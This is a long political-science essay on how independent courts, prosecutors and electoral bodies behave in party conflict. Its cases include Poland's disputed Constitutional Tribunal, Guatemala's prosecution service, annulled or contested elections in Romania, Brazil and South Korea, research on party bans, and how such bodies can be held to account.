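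The government's own choices did not always look neutral. In September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek, who had been a minister under Tusk, to the constitutional court. Notes from Poland reported his election under the headline *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026). Nawrocki set no date for Berek's oath and asked for documents about his legal experience, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026).

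On the afternoon of Friday 30 October, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the new judges, entered the Tribunal with colleagues and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days for obstructing its work. Święczkowski was away from Warsaw, and Nawrocki was leaving for a trip abroad. She said this timing would do the least social harm, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK. „Wybraliśmy termin, który będzie najmniej dotkliwy”* (2026). Riot police kept both suspended men out of the building, but Nawrocki got in and physically clashed with Korwin-Piotrowska.

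Eight judges, all elected in 2026, met on 3 November and advanced disciplinary proceedings against Święczkowski. A valid meeting requires two-thirds of the judges, normally ten of 15, but these judges decided that eight were enough. Święczkowski and Nawrocki called the judges' actions a "coup d'état", according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). PiS had benefited from a similar shortcut in 2016, when only six judges took part in the vote that made Julia Przyłębska a candidate for the Tribunal's presidency, according to Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026).

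On 4 December the eight judges agreed to allocate waiting cases alphabetically to start on a backlog of thousands, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026). They control the building, but their opponents already have an argument for ignoring any judgment they issue.

### Guatemala

In Guatemala, an independent prosecution service tried to stop the winner of the 2023 presidential election from taking office. Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, unexpectedly reached the runoff in June. On 12 July, prosecutors under Consuelo Porras obtained an order suspending his party, Semilla, over allegedly false signatures in its registration papers. The Supreme Electoral Tribunal confirmed the first-round results anyway, and the Constitutional Court blocked the suspension so the runoff could go ahead. Arévalo won it in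 August with about 60 per cent of the valid votes.

Prosecutors then raided the electoral tribunal and seized tally sheets. Congress stripped four of the tribunal's magistrates of immunity, and they left the country. In December prosecutors declared the election void. The tribunal replied that nobody could change the result, and the Constitutional Court ordered Congress to let the elected officials take office. Arévalo became president on 15 January 2024. The two institutions had help from Indigenous leaders, who had organised weeks of road blockades in his support, and from foreign governments, which had put pressure on his opponents.

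The judges of the Constitutional Court had started their terms in 2021 under the outgoing president, Alejandro Giammattei, who had also reappointed Porras. The judges and Porras acted differently in 2023, which shows that officials with a shared political origin do not necessarily behave alike.

Arévalo could not dismiss Porras when he took office because a 2016 reform allowed a president to remove an attorney general only after a criminal conviction. The reform, adopted while prosecutors were pursuing corruption at the top of government, was meant to protect investigators from corrupt politicians, but it now protected an attorney general who had tried to overturn an election. Arévalo proposed changing the law, but Congress did not pass his bill. He worked with a hostile prosecution service for 28 months of a four-year presidency. When Porras's term ended in May 2026, he could choose her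 successor, but the constitution limited him to six candidates nominated by a commission made up mostly of law-school deans.

### Four Latin American bodies in party conflict

Gómez Yuri and Loayza Jordán (2024), in *Fourth-Branch Institutions and Political Oppositions*, argue that no independent body can be above party politics, because whatever it does or declines to do will help one side. They examine how such bodies and opposition parties strengthen or obstruct each other in four countries.

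In Colombia, supporters of President Álvaro Uribe collected more than four million signatures for a referendum to let him seek a third term, and a friendly Congress approved it in 2009. The Constitutional Court could have stopped the referendum on procedural grounds alone, but in 2010 it also held that a third term would violate basic principles of pluralism and alternation in power, although the constitution contains no unamendable clauses. Uribe accepted the ruling. Opposition to a third term from newspapers and from parts of the Conservative Party and Catholic Church had made it safer for the judges to act.

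Peru's ombudsman had less support. The office opened in 1996 under the authoritarian president Alberto Fujimori and could only make recommendations. It investigated abuses in a state sterilisation programme and called the first round of the 2000 election "defective". Opposition politicians used its reports in Congress and the media but were too weak to protect it, so the office avoided confronting Fujimori directly. Some of these politicians accused it of timidity.

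Ecuador's ombudsman sided with Rafael Correa's government, backing a 2013 law that tightened control of the media and a decree that restricted civil society groups. Gómez Yuri and Loayza Jordán do not think the office was merely trying to survive, because it also dissolved its own staff union and persecuted employees who refused to attend government rallies.

Bolivia chose its constitutional judges by popular vote, but only from candidates that a Congress controlled by President Evo Morales's party had selected. In 2016, 51.3 per cent of voters rejected an amendment to let Morales run again. The constitutional court overrode them the next year by ruling that term limits violated his human rights. Many of his opponents lost faith in legal remedies and supported his removal in 2019, when the police and army pressured him to leave office. Some scholars call his removal a coup.

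The four cases support the claim that independent bodies both affect and depend on party competition, although the two scholars did not choose the cases to be representative. The scholars conclude that impartiality is a useful aim when designing an institution but a "blunt instrument" for judging its behaviour. Motives are hard to see, and politicians under investigation will accuse any investigator of bias.

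Their alternative is to tolerate a body that acts in its own institutional interest, as long as it neither grabs too much power nor becomes too cautious to do its job. This standard fits Peru, where an openly defiant ombudsman might have achieved less. It is a poor standard for Colombia, where the court enlarged its own powers by claiming it could review the content of amendments. The good result in Uribe's case does not show that later judges will use those powers well. Thailand's Constitutional Court has also blocked amendments.

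### The purge dilemma

If a new government leaves its predecessor's appointees in place at captured institutions, the defeated party keeps a veto over the new government's decisions. But removing them sets a precedent that the next government could use to remove honest officials too.

How much a new government loses by waiting for an appointee to leave depends mainly on the length of the term. Porras had a little over two years left when Arévalo took office, and he could outlast her. Polt's term would have run until 2037, past the Hungarian elections due in 2030 and 2034, so waiting for him to leave would have let the parliament that elected him limit the next three.

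The argument that removing judges sets a precedent is weaker when the other side has already done it. Fidesz and PiS had removed judges themselves, so they would not need an example from Magyar or Tusk to do it again. But a second use of the method still does harm, because voters hear both main parties defend it and a later government can cite either one.

Supporters of a purge often point to the size of the election victory. Sadurski quotes Jan-Werner Müller, a critic of populism, who thinks Magyar can "credibly claim a mandate" to undo Orbán's project because he won more votes than Fidesz ever did. Orbán claimed the same kind of mandate in 2010, when he called his victory a "revolution at the voting booths". A large vote can justify new policies, but it is not evidence that a particular judge is biased.

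A government has a better case for removing an appointee when the original appointment was unlawful. This applies to the three disputed seats in Poland, but not to Sulyok, whom parliament elected under the rules in force. If the complaint is about an official's conduct, the fair remedy is an individual hearing before people whom neither side controls. Such people may be hard to find in a country with captured courts. Ukraine dealt with a similar problem in 2018 and 2019 by letting foreign experts block unsuitable candidates for its new anti-corruption court.

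Whether replacing appointees repairs an institution or captures it again also depends on how the government chooses their successors. Tisza can meet Hungary's two-thirds requirement alone, just as Fidesz could. To show that he wants impartial institutions, Magyar could require each nominee to win votes from at least one opposition party. He would be giving up some of his own influence, and Fidesz could no longer fairly say that he had only replaced Orbán's loyalists with his own.

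### Telling partisan conduct from impartial conduct

The most direct test for partisanship is to compare how the same officials treat similar cases before and after a change of government. Suppose judges chosen by party A strike down 5 per cent of the laws they review while A governs, and 30 per cent after party B wins. The increase could come from partisanship, from B passing more unconstitutional laws, or from A, now in opposition, bringing more challenges.

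Comparing A's judges with judges chosen by other parties can help to separate these explanations if both groups sit on the same cases. If the other judges' rate rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, the quality of the laws probably does not explain the much larger rise among A's judges. The comparison still does not show which group was biased, and it cannot be made on a court with only one party's appointees, such as Poland's Tribunal when Tusk took office.

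A judge's ruling against the politicians who appointed them is more persuasive evidence of independence if those politicians are still strong. Jacob Zuma made Mogoeng Mogoeng chief justice of South Africa in 2011, and Mogoeng wrote the 2016 Nkandla judgment against Zuma while he was still president. In Colombia, Uribe had been in power for more than seven years when the court ended his campaign for a third term. Its judges had more reason to favour him then than in 2005, when the court allowed his first re-election.

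A ruling against a weakened patron is weaker evidence of independence. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that Argentine Supreme Court judges between 1976 and 1995 ruled against governments more often as those governments neared their end. Some of these judges may have wanted to please the next government. In December 2023, after Morales had fallen out with President Luis Arce, Bolivia's court reversed its position and held that there is no human right to unlimited re-election. The judges may have been siding with whoever held power, but different judges were in office by then, and they also had a good legal reason to change course because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had rejected the earlier reasoning in 2021.

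Judges and prosecutors can also show bias through the cases they neglect. Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026) reports Korwin-Piotrowska's claim that the Polish Tribunal under Święczkowski decided no constitutional complaints from citizens in 2026. She is his opponent, but anyone can check her claim against the court's records. A researcher could see whether politicians' applications moved faster than citizens' complaints, and whether the same was true before PiS lost power. In Guatemala, a researcher could similarly check whether prosecutors investigated other parties' registration papers as thoroughly as Semilla's.

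The eight new Polish judges now face the same test of whether they will rule against the government that chose them while it is still in power. They have about a year, because Poland must hold its next parliamentary election by late 2027.

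## Whether strong intervention provokes backlash

Even an impartial guarantor institution can do harm if blocking a popular leader makes him more popular. Critics of unelected bodies often predict this, while supporters of bans reply that a politician barred from running cannot win. Both are predictions about how people will react, so evidence can help settle the dispute.

The word "backlash" covers three reactions. People may lose trust in the body that intervened, the leader or his allies may gain votes, or politicians and protesters may attack the body's powers or its members. One can happen without the others. A court may lose the trust of a leader's supporters without changing an election, because they already intended to vote for him. After Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Future Forward party, the party's successor won almost twice as many seats, but the court kept all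 its powers.

The table compares three recent interventions. Its last two rows give the vote share of the targeted politician's camp in the presidential election before the intervention and in the next one.

| | Romania | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and date | Constitutional Court, 6 December 2024 | Superior Electoral Court, 30 June 2023 | Constitutional Court, 4 April 2025 |
| Decision | Annulled the presidential election | Barred Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030 | Removed President Yoon Suk Yeol |
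| Ground | Covert online campaigning and undeclared funding | Abuse of power and misuse of official media | Unconstitutional use of martial law |
| Judges' vote | Unanimous | 5–2 | 8–0 |
| Next presidential election | May 2025 | October 2026 | June 2025 |
| Vote before | 36.8% (two candidates, first round) | 49.1% (runoff) | 48.6% |
| Vote after | 41.0% (one candidate, first round) | 48.2% (runoff) | 41.2% |

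### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom pollsters had barely noticed, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. Two days later the authorities declassified intelligence reports about the campaign, and on 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court annulled the whole election. The next day, Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning".

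The judges cited hidden uses of digital technology and AI to manipulate voters, and campaign money from undeclared sources. They were not ruling on a candidate's complaint. They relied on a clause that tells the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure and to confirm the results. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) points out that a Romanian statute sets detailed rules for annulment when a competitor requests it, but that the judges did not mention it.

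JD Vance, the US vice-president, attacked the annulment at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. If a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, he said, "it wasn't very strong to begin with". This is a fair warning against overreacting to online propaganda, but it does not address the complaint about undeclared money, which breaks election law however strong a country's democracy is.

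The Venice Commission's standards for annulling elections are more useful than Vance's remark. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) explains that the commission declined to judge the Romanian decision itself. Under the standards, a court should annul an election only as a last resort, and only if irregularities may have affected the outcome. If it acts without a complaint, it needs a clear legal basis. It must let the affected candidates present evidence and arguments, and not rely solely on classified intelligence.

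The commission does not require proof that the result would have been different, because it thinks that standard would be too hard to meet. In Romania, only 2,740 votes separated the second and third candidates, so almost any serious irregularity could have changed who reached the runoff. In a race that close, the procedural standards have to be the main limit on annulment. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* judged that the ruling breached most of the commission's principles. The court had acted on its own initiative, without first hearing Georgescu, and had relied mainly on material from the intelligence services. Declassifying that material partly addressed the concern about secrecy, but it did not let anyone test the agencies' conclusions before the judges acted on them.

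In a telephone survey by the polling firm IRES, 62 per cent of respondents called the annulment of Romania's presidential election a bad decision and 35 per cent called it a good one (Romania Insider, *Two in three Romanians believe scrapping presidential elections was a bad decision*, 2025). An election specialist quoted in infonews.ca's *Romania's presidential election redo is a high-stakes test of its democracy* thought the annulment had damaged already low trust in institutions. That is plausible, but disapproval of one ruling does not show how far trust in the court fell.

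The electoral backlash was smaller than it first seemed. Polls in early 2025 put Georgescu at around 40 per cent in a new first round, but he now had the support of George Simion, the leader of the far-right party AUR, who had won 13.9 per cent against him in November. The fair comparison is therefore with the 36.8 per cent they won between them in that election.

In March the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy, and the court upheld the decision. *The presidential elections of 2024/2025* (Andreescu, 2025) examines that ruling alongside the annulment. Simion ran in Georgescu's place and won 41 per cent in the first round in May, about four points more than the two men's combined share in the annulled first round. He then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, a centrist, by 46.4 per cent to 53.6. The annulment may have caused some of the four-point gain. But we can't tell whether the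 intervention helped or hurt the far right overall, because nobody knows how Georgescu would have done in the runoff that the court cancelled.

According to CIVICUS Lens, Simion then alleged foreign interference, asked the same court to use its disputed power to annul his defeat, and called the result a coup when he failed. Dan had promised a detailed report explaining the original annulment, but the Green European Journal noted in 2026 that he still had not released it.

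### Bolsonaro's disqualification

In July 2022 Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, summoned foreign ambassadors to his official residence and attacked the country's electronic voting system without evidence. State television broadcast the speech. He narrowly lost the election that October to Lula, whose own disqualification had helped Bolsonaro win in 2018. The following June, the electoral court ruled that the speech had been an abuse of office, for which a statute fixes the penalty at eight years' ineligibility for elected office.

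The ban kept Bolsonaro off the ballot in 2026 but did little to weaken his movement. His son Flávio led the first round with about 47 per cent to Lula's 45 and lost the runoff by 48.21 per cent to 51.79, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio's share was about four points higher than his father's in the first round of 2022 and one point lower in the runoff. By then the Supreme Court had also sentenced his father to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup, so the vote cannot show what voters thought of the disqualification alone.

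A late decision to extend voting by two hours caused chaos at some polling places on the day of the runoff, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede. He argued that Justice Cristiano Zanin's extension order had treated voters unequally (Senado Notícias, *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação*, 2026). He had asked for an extension himself, according to Mori and Aquino's *Flávio Bolsonaro não reconhece vitória de Lula* (2026). Members of the electoral court said the extra time could not explain Lula's lead of 4.4 million votes (Imirante, *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição*, 2026).

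Flávio Bolsonaro later dropped his request to annul the election and sought to have Lula's ticket struck down instead, according to Correio do Povo's *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição*. The electoral court would have to use against Lula a power much like the one it had used against Flávio's father, Jair.

The disqualification is unlikely to have caused this refusal to accept defeat, because Bolsonaro's supporters were already hostile. They stormed the Supreme Court, Congress and presidential palace in January 2023, almost six months before the electoral court barred him.

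Recent polls on trust in Brazil's judges concern the Supreme Court, which supplies three of the electoral court's seven members. In a September 2026 Datafolha survey, 47 per cent of respondents rated the Supreme Court's work bad or terrible, the highest share since the series began in 2019, according to Band's *Datafolha*. A Quaest poll that month found that distrust had risen ten points to 56 per cent, while the share with strong trust had halved to 9 per cent, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Desconfiança com o STF cresce 10 pontos e alcança 56%* (2026).

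Anger among Bolsonaro's supporters cannot fully explain the decline in the court's ratings. Only 32 per cent of Lula's voters rated the court good or excellent, compared with 6 per cent of Flávio's, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Avaliação negativa do STF sobe para 47% e bate recorde, aponta Datafolha* (2026). The decline also came three years after the disqualification, during a scandal over a failed bank, Banco Master, which the press had linked to some of the justices. The newspaper Gazeta do Povo filed its story on the Datafolha poll, *STF bate recorde de reprovação, com 47% de ruim ou péssimo* (Desideri, 2026), under the bank's name.

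Datafolha also found that 76 per cent of voters thought the Supreme Court had too much power, although 71 per cent considered it essential to democracy, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Datafolha* (2026). Many evidently held both views. In November 2023 the Senate voted by 52 to 18 for a constitutional amendment to stop single justices from suspending laws. Some senators wanted to punish the court, but someone who values an independent court could also reasonably support the change.

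### Yoon Suk Yeol's removal

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly and the election commission. Legislators got into the chamber and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. On 14 December they impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which required votes from his own party.

The Constitutional Court then had to confirm or reject the impeachment. Its eight judges unanimously found that no emergency had justified martial law, that Yoon had used troops to obstruct the legislature, and that these violations were serious enough to outweigh the harm of removing an elected president. They also criticised the opposition-led Assembly for failing to seek a compromise with him. Yoon's supporters had made the same complaint for months, and the judgment at least showed that the judges had considered it.

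Much of the backlash came before the ruling. Gallup Korea found that support for removing Yoon fell from 75 per cent in mid-December to 57 per cent in the days before the court decided. Support for his People Power Party recovered from 24 to 39 per cent between mid-December and mid-January. On 19 January, after a Seoul district court approved a warrant to detain him, his supporters broke into the courthouse and smashed windows and equipment.

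Acceptance was broader after the Constitutional Court ruled. A week later, 69 per cent told Gallup Korea that it had decided correctly and 25 per cent that it had not. Leaders of Yoon's party said they accepted the decision. Broad acceptance had been uncertain, since just before the ruling 44 per cent of respondents to the National Barometer Survey had said they would not accept one they disagreed with. However, many of those respondents wanted Yoon removed, so the ruling did not test whether they would reject one they opposed.

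The constitution required an election within 60 days. Kim Moon-soo, the party's candidate, who had opposed the impeachment, won 41.2 per cent, about seven points less than Yoon in 2022. Lee Jun-seok, a conservative who had supported the impeachment, won another 8.3 per cent. The total conservative vote therefore hardly changed, but Yoon's defenders gained no votes from his removal.

### Studies of bans and convictions

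In *Is Militant Democracy Effective?*, Schmotz and Gerschewski observe that there is still remarkably little systematic evidence on whether party bans strengthen democracy. Kao and Weigand compiled the largest dataset for *The After Party*, covering 1,357 party bans in 120 countries since 1900. They compared how support for a banned party's wider political faction changed after a ban with changes elsewhere over the same period. Bans had no effect on the faction's vote share in mature democracies, but they diverted about half of the votes in autocracies.

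Kao and Weigand explain that banned parties often come back, voters move to similar parties, and other parties copy the banned party's platform to attract them. They find that a ban can make the banned party's faction more likely to enter government. West Germany banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, and three years later the right-wing German Party gained the premiership of Lower Saxony for the only time. A ban can therefore fail to remove a political movement even if it doesn't make the movement more popular.

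Spain banned Batasuna, the political wing of the Basque armed group ETA, from local elections in every Basque municipality in 2003 but only some in 2007, and the party was legal again by 2011. Arenas (2021), in *Party Bans*, found that support for the party was lower where the ban had lasted longer, apparently because voters had learned about other parties. This counts against the idea that bans always strengthen their targets. But comparing municipalities cannot detect a backlash that raised support equally in all of them.

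Voters may also punish a convicted politician who stays on the ballot. Brazil's electoral judges rule on every candidacy, but candidates whose appeals are undecided on election day can still receive votes. Assumpcao (2019), in *Electoral Crime Under Democracy*, studied local candidates in this position between 2004 and 2016. He used appeal decisions issued after the vote, which voters could not have known about, to separate the effect of earlier rulings from the candidates' other weaknesses. A conviction for an electoral offence cut a candidate's vote share by 12.9 percentage points and the chance of winning by 10.3 points.

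These effects are large, but few town council candidates have followers who, like Bolsonaro's and Georgescu's, would treat a conviction as an attack on themselves. The study also concerns information about wrongdoing, which leaves the choice with voters, whereas a ban takes it away.

Survey experiments can better isolate people's reactions. In a thesis at Central European University, Heckhausen randomly assigned 605 Germans to different messages about measures against the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). She found no statistically significant effect on support for the party, but participants who read about a possible ban in the AfD's own terms became less supportive of the democratic regime. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change in votes. Even if she had used only two equal groups, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could easily have been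 chance.

Predicting a backlash can itself also affect opinion. Yang and Mares (2024), in *How deep is public support for militant democracy?*, found that messages about a political backlash substantially reduced support for an AfD ban among voters of centrist parties. An extremist party therefore has a reason to predict a backlash publicly, whether or not one would happen.

### What the comparisons cannot show

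Courts and commissions do not choose their targets at random, which is a problem for all the comparisons of real interventions. They often act when a politician is becoming more popular. Suppose a candidate's support is rising by two points a month when a court bars him, and three months later his replacement is six points above where he was. Someone who simply compared support before and after the ban would attribute the whole increase to it, although support might have risen just as much without it.

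Studies could also make the opposite error and understate the risk of backlash. Judges who fear riots or retaliation may leave the most dangerous cases alone, in which case researchers would observe only the interventions least likely to provoke backlash.

Low trust among a banned politician's supporters may also have causes other than the ban, since leaders can teach their followers to distrust judges even without a hostile ruling. In *Identification with an Anti-System Party Undermines Diffuse Political Support*, Arzheimer used a German panel survey that began in 2013 and found that people who came to identify with the AfD lost trust in the Federal Constitutional Court, although the court had not banned the party.

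Experiments avoid the selection problem but test a much weaker stimulus. Participants read a paragraph about a hypothetical ban rather than seeing a court remove the candidate they planned to vote for. Researchers also cannot learn from a questionnaire given a few minutes later whether people will protest or change their vote in a year.

### Rules, unanimity, reasons and new elections

The Korean and Romanian courts were both unanimous, so unanimity does not explain why Koreans accepted their court's ruling more readily than Romanians did. It may still make rulings a little easier to accept. In a 2009 experiment by Zink, Spriggs and Scott, *Courting the Public*, participants were more willing to accept unanimous US Supreme Court decisions than divided ones, though they had much less at stake than a candidate's supporters do.

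An explanation based on how clear the rules were fits the cases better. South Korea's constitution provides for impeachment, a trial and a new election within a fixed time, and Brazilian law set the length of Bolsonaro's ban. The Romanian judges relied instead on a general duty to supervise elections, and they reversed a decision they had made four days earlier.

Backlash probably depends less on the reasons judges give than on whether the public can check the facts behind them. Koreans watched soldiers enter parliament on live television, and Brazilians could watch Bolsonaro's speech, but Romanians had to trust intelligence agencies' account of what had happened on social media. South Korea's judges also had the backing of an elected legislature, two-thirds of which had already voted against the president.

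A prompt new election lets voters respond to a court's annulment, but only if they have much the same choice as before. In July 2016 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff because officials had mishandled postal votes and released results early, although there was no evidence of deliberate fraud. The same two candidates stood again that December, and Alexander Van der Bellen won again. Romania also held a new election, but Georgescu's supporters could not vote for him again.

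Even a ruling based on a public trial can leave many people suspicious. A French court convicted the far-right leader Marine Le Pen of misusing European Parliament funds and barred her from standing for election. In an Elabe poll reported by LaPresse (2025), 57 per cent of respondents considered the decision normal, but 42 per cent thought that a wish to keep her out of the 2027 election had influenced it. In July 2026 an appeal court largely upheld the conviction but shortened the ban, and she announced her candidacy within hours (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Voters will therefore be able to judge her conduct for themselves.

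The three national cases differ in too many ways to show which feature explains their different outcomes. They are better evidence against two simple predictions, that intervention reliably makes its target more popular and that removing a leader reliably weakens the movement behind him.

### Unpopular rulings and illegitimate ones

Critics sometimes argue that because a ruling will provoke backlash, the body had no right to make it. The risk of backlash bears on whether a ruling is prudent, but normative legitimacy is a separate question that polls cannot measure. Sixty-two per cent of Romanians disliked the annulment and 69 per cent of Koreans approved of Yoon's removal, but neither figure establishes whether the decision was lawful. If a popular president stuffs ballot boxes, a court should annul his victory even if most voters object.

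Still, the two questions are connected because, on Khaitan's account, a guarantor's legitimacy depends partly on whether its design makes it effective. A power protects a constitutional rule poorly if it regularly provokes politicians into destroying the institution that holds it. This is a reason for constitution-makers to prefer narrow powers and for judges to choose the mildest remedy the law allows, such as a fine or a recount in the affected districts.

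The risk of backlash is a weak reason for judges to ignore a clear violation. If they excuse any politician whose supporters threaten unrest, the law will bind only politicians with peaceful or unenthusiastic followers. A leader who expected to lose in court would also have a reason to make his supporters angrier before the ruling.

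## How independent bodies can be held to account without being controlled

Judges who ignore threats of unrest may still misread the law or favour a friend, so someone must be able to correct them. But anyone with enough power to correct an independent body may use that power to control it, and so may need oversight too.

### The regress of guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, mocking husbands who locked up their wives and trusted the men at the door. Centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) asked whether Juvenal's pessimism was justified.

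Hurwicz distinguished the game that the rules describe from the "true game" that people play. The true game includes illegal moves, such as taking a bribe, and enforcement succeeds when those moves are less attractive than legal ones. Hurwicz disagreed with economists who argue that a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, needs no enforcement. He replied that their argument considers only legal moves. An honest count may be an election official's best legal option, but taking a bribe may still pay better.

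A supervisor can punish the official, but the supervisor may take a share of the bribe, and so may the supervisor's supervisor. Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He suggested several ways in which the chain could end:

- Some people, whom he called "intervenors", will not act corruptly and have enough power or public respect to stop others. He thought they might be rare.
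- Ambition can have the same effect. In one agency, staff passed part of their bribes up to their supervisors until senior judicial officials set up a sting, which advanced those officials' own careers.
- Voters can dismiss an elected supervisor who tolerates corruption, so they act as guardians above all the others.

Voters are less able to check the guardian when it is an electoral commission. They cannot dismiss the commissioners, and they can dismiss politicians only if somebody counts the votes honestly. Countries create electoral commissions because they cannot take for granted the free voting that Hurwicz assumed.

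Hurwicz also described guards who watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, every guard is watched and no fourth is necessary. Hurwicz said this works if watching makes people behave truthfully, which is a large assumption. If the three could steal a treasure worth 90 and share it equally, each would gain 30 by keeping quiet, so a selfish guard would report the others only for a reward above 30. With nine guards, each share would be 10, so a reward above 10 would be enough. But somebody outside the circle would still have to pay the reward and punish the thieves.

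Relying on a small group of officials to oversee one another is especially risky when they owe each other their jobs. Thai senators approve the election commissioners who decide whether to prosecute senators for fraud, which gives each group a reason to protect the other.

### Information, debate and consequences

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. It has three parts:

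1. Information: the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. Debate: the forum can question the actor and judge the answers.
3. Consequences: the actor may suffer, or benefit, as a result.

Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, so consulting the public beforehand does not count. Publishing documents is not enough either, because a forum might never examine them. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against officials, usually leave enforcement to parliament.

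This definition helps separate accountability from control. A minister who controls an agency can tell it what to decide, while a court that reviews the agency's decision can only respond afterwards. Bovens points out that many forums never delegated any power to the actor, so they have no claim to direct its work. However, the difference shrinks as penalties become more severe. A commissioner whom the prime minister can dismiss has reason to follow the prime minister's wishes without being instructed to.

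Khaitan would reduce this danger by making a guarantor answer to people who want the rule it protects upheld, such as opposition parties and journalists, and not to those it restrains. He considers this accountability essential because a captured guarantor's reputation may give credibility to the people destroying that rule.

His answer identifies suitable critics but gives them little power. Opposition parties usually lack the votes to impose consequences, and journalists can only publish. The opposition also does not always want a stronger guarantor. After South Korea's election commission mishandled local elections in June 2026, the governing party called for tighter oversight, while the main opposition party wanted to disband the commission (Park, 2026, *Parties push for constitutional reform of election agency*). The problem is harder for an anti-corruption agency, because every large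 party may have members it wants to protect.

### Published reasons

Requiring an independent body to publish its reasons leaves the decision with that body but lets others check its reasoning. However, because the body writes the reasons itself, it can leave out awkward evidence or invent a respectable argument for a choice it made on other grounds.

An independent body's reasons are most useful when somebody can compare them with another record. In 2021 South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld a decision to set aside a report by the Public Protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, that accused President Cyril Ramaphosa of misleading parliament. Because the report was published, the judges could compare it with the ethics code for ministers, and they found that she had changed the code's wording. She said she had relied on another version of the code.

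There is less evidence that a duty to give reasons makes officials decide more fairly in the first place. The duty provides information, but other people have to use it to question the officials.

### Parliamentary hearings

A parliamentary committee can publicly question the officials who run an independent body. The committee's majority normally decides whom to call and often belongs to the governing party, so it can harass an official who has investigated ministers or go easy on one who has not. Letting opposition members chair the committee, or call some of its witnesses, would make both abuses harder.

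South Korea's National Assembly began a 45-day investigation of the election commission after ballot papers ran out at dozens of polling stations on 3 June 2026 and the commission's chief resigned, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea parliament launches probe into election ballot shortages* (2026). An 18-member committee called 43 witnesses. The former chairman accepted responsibility for oversight failures and the acting chairman apologised, but other important commissioners stayed away. *South Korea Probes Election Watchdog Over Ballot Shortage* (2026) reports that legislators called their absence a collective act of defiance.

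Further consequences depended on other institutions. On 30 July the governing and opposition parties agreed on a law to appoint a special prosecutor, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). This was a fairly good outcome, because neither side could easily use the investigation against the other. The case was also politically easy, since voters of every party had gone without ballots.

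### Outside audit in South Korea

The same commission had already disputed who could inspect it. In May 2023 it faced allegations that senior officials had arranged jobs for their children. South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection, which belongs to the executive, began to examine the commission's hiring. The commission resisted and asked the Constitutional Court to rule that the board had no right to do so.

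On 27 February 2025 all eight judges agreed with the commission that executive auditors may not inspect how an independent constitutional body does its work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court* (2025). They added that the ruling did not create a "sanctuary" for corruption and that the commission had to resolve doubts about its own internal audits.

The auditors released their findings the same day. They had examined 291 rounds of recruitment over ten years and found 878 irregularities, with at least one in every round, according to The Korea Herald's *Blind spot* (2025). They asked for disciplinary action against 32 current and former officials (The Asia Business Daily, *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Results Before Constitutional Court Ruling*). The commission promised to make its internal auditors more independent.

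Courts later overturned some of the disciplinary actions. One employee had appointed two ineligible candidates in October 2021. The law allows three years to start disciplinary proceedings, and the commission voted to discipline him in March 2025, about five months too late. An audit normally suspends the time limit, but a Seoul court held that an unlawful audit could not do so, according to Jang (2026), in *Courts overturn disciplinary actions against election commission staff, citing illegal audit*. The court also criticised the commission for abandoning its own planned audit when it agreed to accept the board's. The commission has appealed.

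South Korea's Constitutional Court had good reason to keep the president's auditors out of the election commission. Less than three months before the ruling, President Yoon had sent soldiers to the commission's offices during his attempt at martial law. If auditors had broad power to inspect the commission's work, a later president could have used them to pressure it more quietly. But the judges left the commission to audit itself, even though its officials had hired people improperly for a decade and its managers had not stopped them. *Why Korea's election watchdog became untouchable* (Yi, 2026) quotes the political scientist Shin Yul, who thinks the commission grew into an "untouchable" institution.

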